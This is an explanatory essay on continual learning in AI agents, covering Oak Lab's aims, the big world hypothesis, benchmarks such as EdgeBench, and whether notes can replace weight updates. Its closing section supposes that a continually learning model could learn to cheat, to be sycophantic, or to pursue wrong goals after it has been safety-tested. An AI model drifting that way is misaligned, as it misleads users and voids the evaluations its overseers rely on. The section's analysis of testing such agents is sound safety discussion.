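Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, and want an agent that runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed accepted that running a trillion-weight model on 20 watts is impossible with current technology and suggested it might take five to ten years.

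Their main argument is the big world hypothesis. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), which announces a talk by Javed, states that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. It must use an approximation that suits its current surroundings and revise it when they change. Sutton adds that the world contains other agents as complex as the learner, which the learner could never model fully.

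Standard benchmarks hardly test whether an agent can keep learning after it is deployed. An Atari console has only 128 bytes of working memory, far less than DQN's network takes up, so the agent is larger than its world. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple world in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and collects mushrooms whose value may change over time. Methods for preserving plasticity helped somewhat, but giving the agent a memory of what it had seen helped more. Even the agents with memory did worse than a hand-written search program, and their limits were even clearer in a version with endless new tasks.

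Sutton calls reliance on synthetic data "a big mistake". A program that generates data describes a much smaller world than the real one, and Javed argues that people must still decide which data are worth generating. To make training data for a drone that navigates by echoes, as bats do, someone would first have to understand how it should fly, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need such an expert. Sutton and Javed don't object to simulation itself, but they want the agent to learn its own simulator so that it can correct the simulator's errors.

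The objection is strongest for physical skills, where a simulator's mistakes matter most. It is weaker for software, where DeepSeek's agents already build, attempt and repair many of the programming tasks its models train on, although people designed that process.

Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". In his cure, each weight gets its own learned step size, which is tiny for most weights, so that a new example changes only the few that should change. The network also keeps trying out new random units, as in continual backpropagation. Javed says that developers could not add this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

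So far, the experiments with continual backpropagation have measured only whether networks could still learn. They either ignored old tasks or kept training on them, so they do not show that the method prevents forgetting. Sutton and Javed expect to combine the two parts over the next couple of years.

### Can context and notes replace weight changes?

Most developers instead keep the weights fixed and rely on the agent to learn through its context and written notes, releasing a newly trained model every few months. Some companies update more often. Javed mentions the programming tool Cursor, which collects data from many users and then updates its model in one batch. He objects that a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with every other user.

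Fixed-weight models have achieved a great deal. AdA learned the hidden rules of new tasks through memory alone, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 once its harness preserved its reasoning, and AI solved open mathematical problems in 2026. *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed team, provides the best direct evidence that such agents learn while they work. It contains 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and formal mathematics, which take human experts 57 hours on average. An agent works for at least 12 hours, runs its own tests and can submit its work to a hidden judge for feedback.

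Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, kept improving throughout the 12 hours. Their scores, averaged over all the tasks, closely followed the same kind of S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, but with hours of work in place of training computation. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the later scores to within a point on average.

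Agents that worked continuously did better than agents that started over several times, so they were using their experience and not just making more attempts. Longer contexts also helped. The team estimates that learning speed has doubled about every three months across models released since September 2025.

However, *EdgeBench* records the best score so far, so an agent's score cannot fall even if it forgets something useful. Each run also covers only one task, whereas *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether agents carry lessons from one task to the next. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for that benchmark reports each system's "gain", which is its reward minus what the same system earns without memory of earlier tasks. Leading models often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems built to manage memory did worse than models that simply kept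 the earlier experience in their context.

The limited size of a context is a problem for the view that an agent can keep learning through notes alone. The longest context in the EdgeBench runs held about a million tokens, which a single 90-minute task can use up. A working year of such tasks would produce over a billion tokens, so the agent would have to compress more than 99.9% of its experience into notes or lose it.

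### Which tasks would settle the question?

The big world hypothesis implies that an agent must keep adapting, but it does not by itself imply that the agent's weights must change, since AdA adapts with fixed weights. Javed replies that extra context only changes the model's state, which the model can use only in ways it has already learned. Sutton similarly says that a language model formed its concepts by changing its weights, so it should keep forming them that way.

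A task can help decide between these views if its lessons are hard to write down, too long to fit in the context, and specific to one agent, so that the developer's next model won't include them. One example is flying by echoes, since an agent could hardly describe in notes how to respond to every sound. Another is a year of work on one company's private software. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same stream of experience and the same computing budget, let only one change its weights, and regularly test both on new and old tasks. If the copy with fixed weights kept up with the other long after its context had filled, which twelve-hour tasks are too short to show, weight changes would be unnecessary for that kind of work.

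### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Safety test results apply only to the weights that were tested. If Gray Swan measured how often a model cheats and the model then learned from its users, the result might no longer hold. The model could also learn sycophancy from their approval. If each customer's copy learned separately, the developer would have a different agent to test for each customer.

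Some failures also appear late. In the ant experiments by McCutcheon and colleagues, agents trained with ordinary Adam walked well at first. Their dormant units multiplied faster after 200 to 300 million steps, at about the time their performance fell. Testing such an agent after 100 million steps would have revealed little wrong with it.

Batch updates are easier to manage, because the developer can test each new version before releasing it and go back to the old one if it fails. Notes can also change the behaviour of an agent with fixed weights, but people can read and delete them, unlike a change spread over billions of weights. Sutton acknowledges that a language model's knowledge stays correct because the model is frozen after its final training. He says Oak Lab's greatest ambition is a mind that keeps itself coherent as it learns, instead of "drifting off into crazy land". Even if the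 lab succeeds, the agent could learn to pursue the wrong goals, so developers would have to keep testing it as long as it learns.
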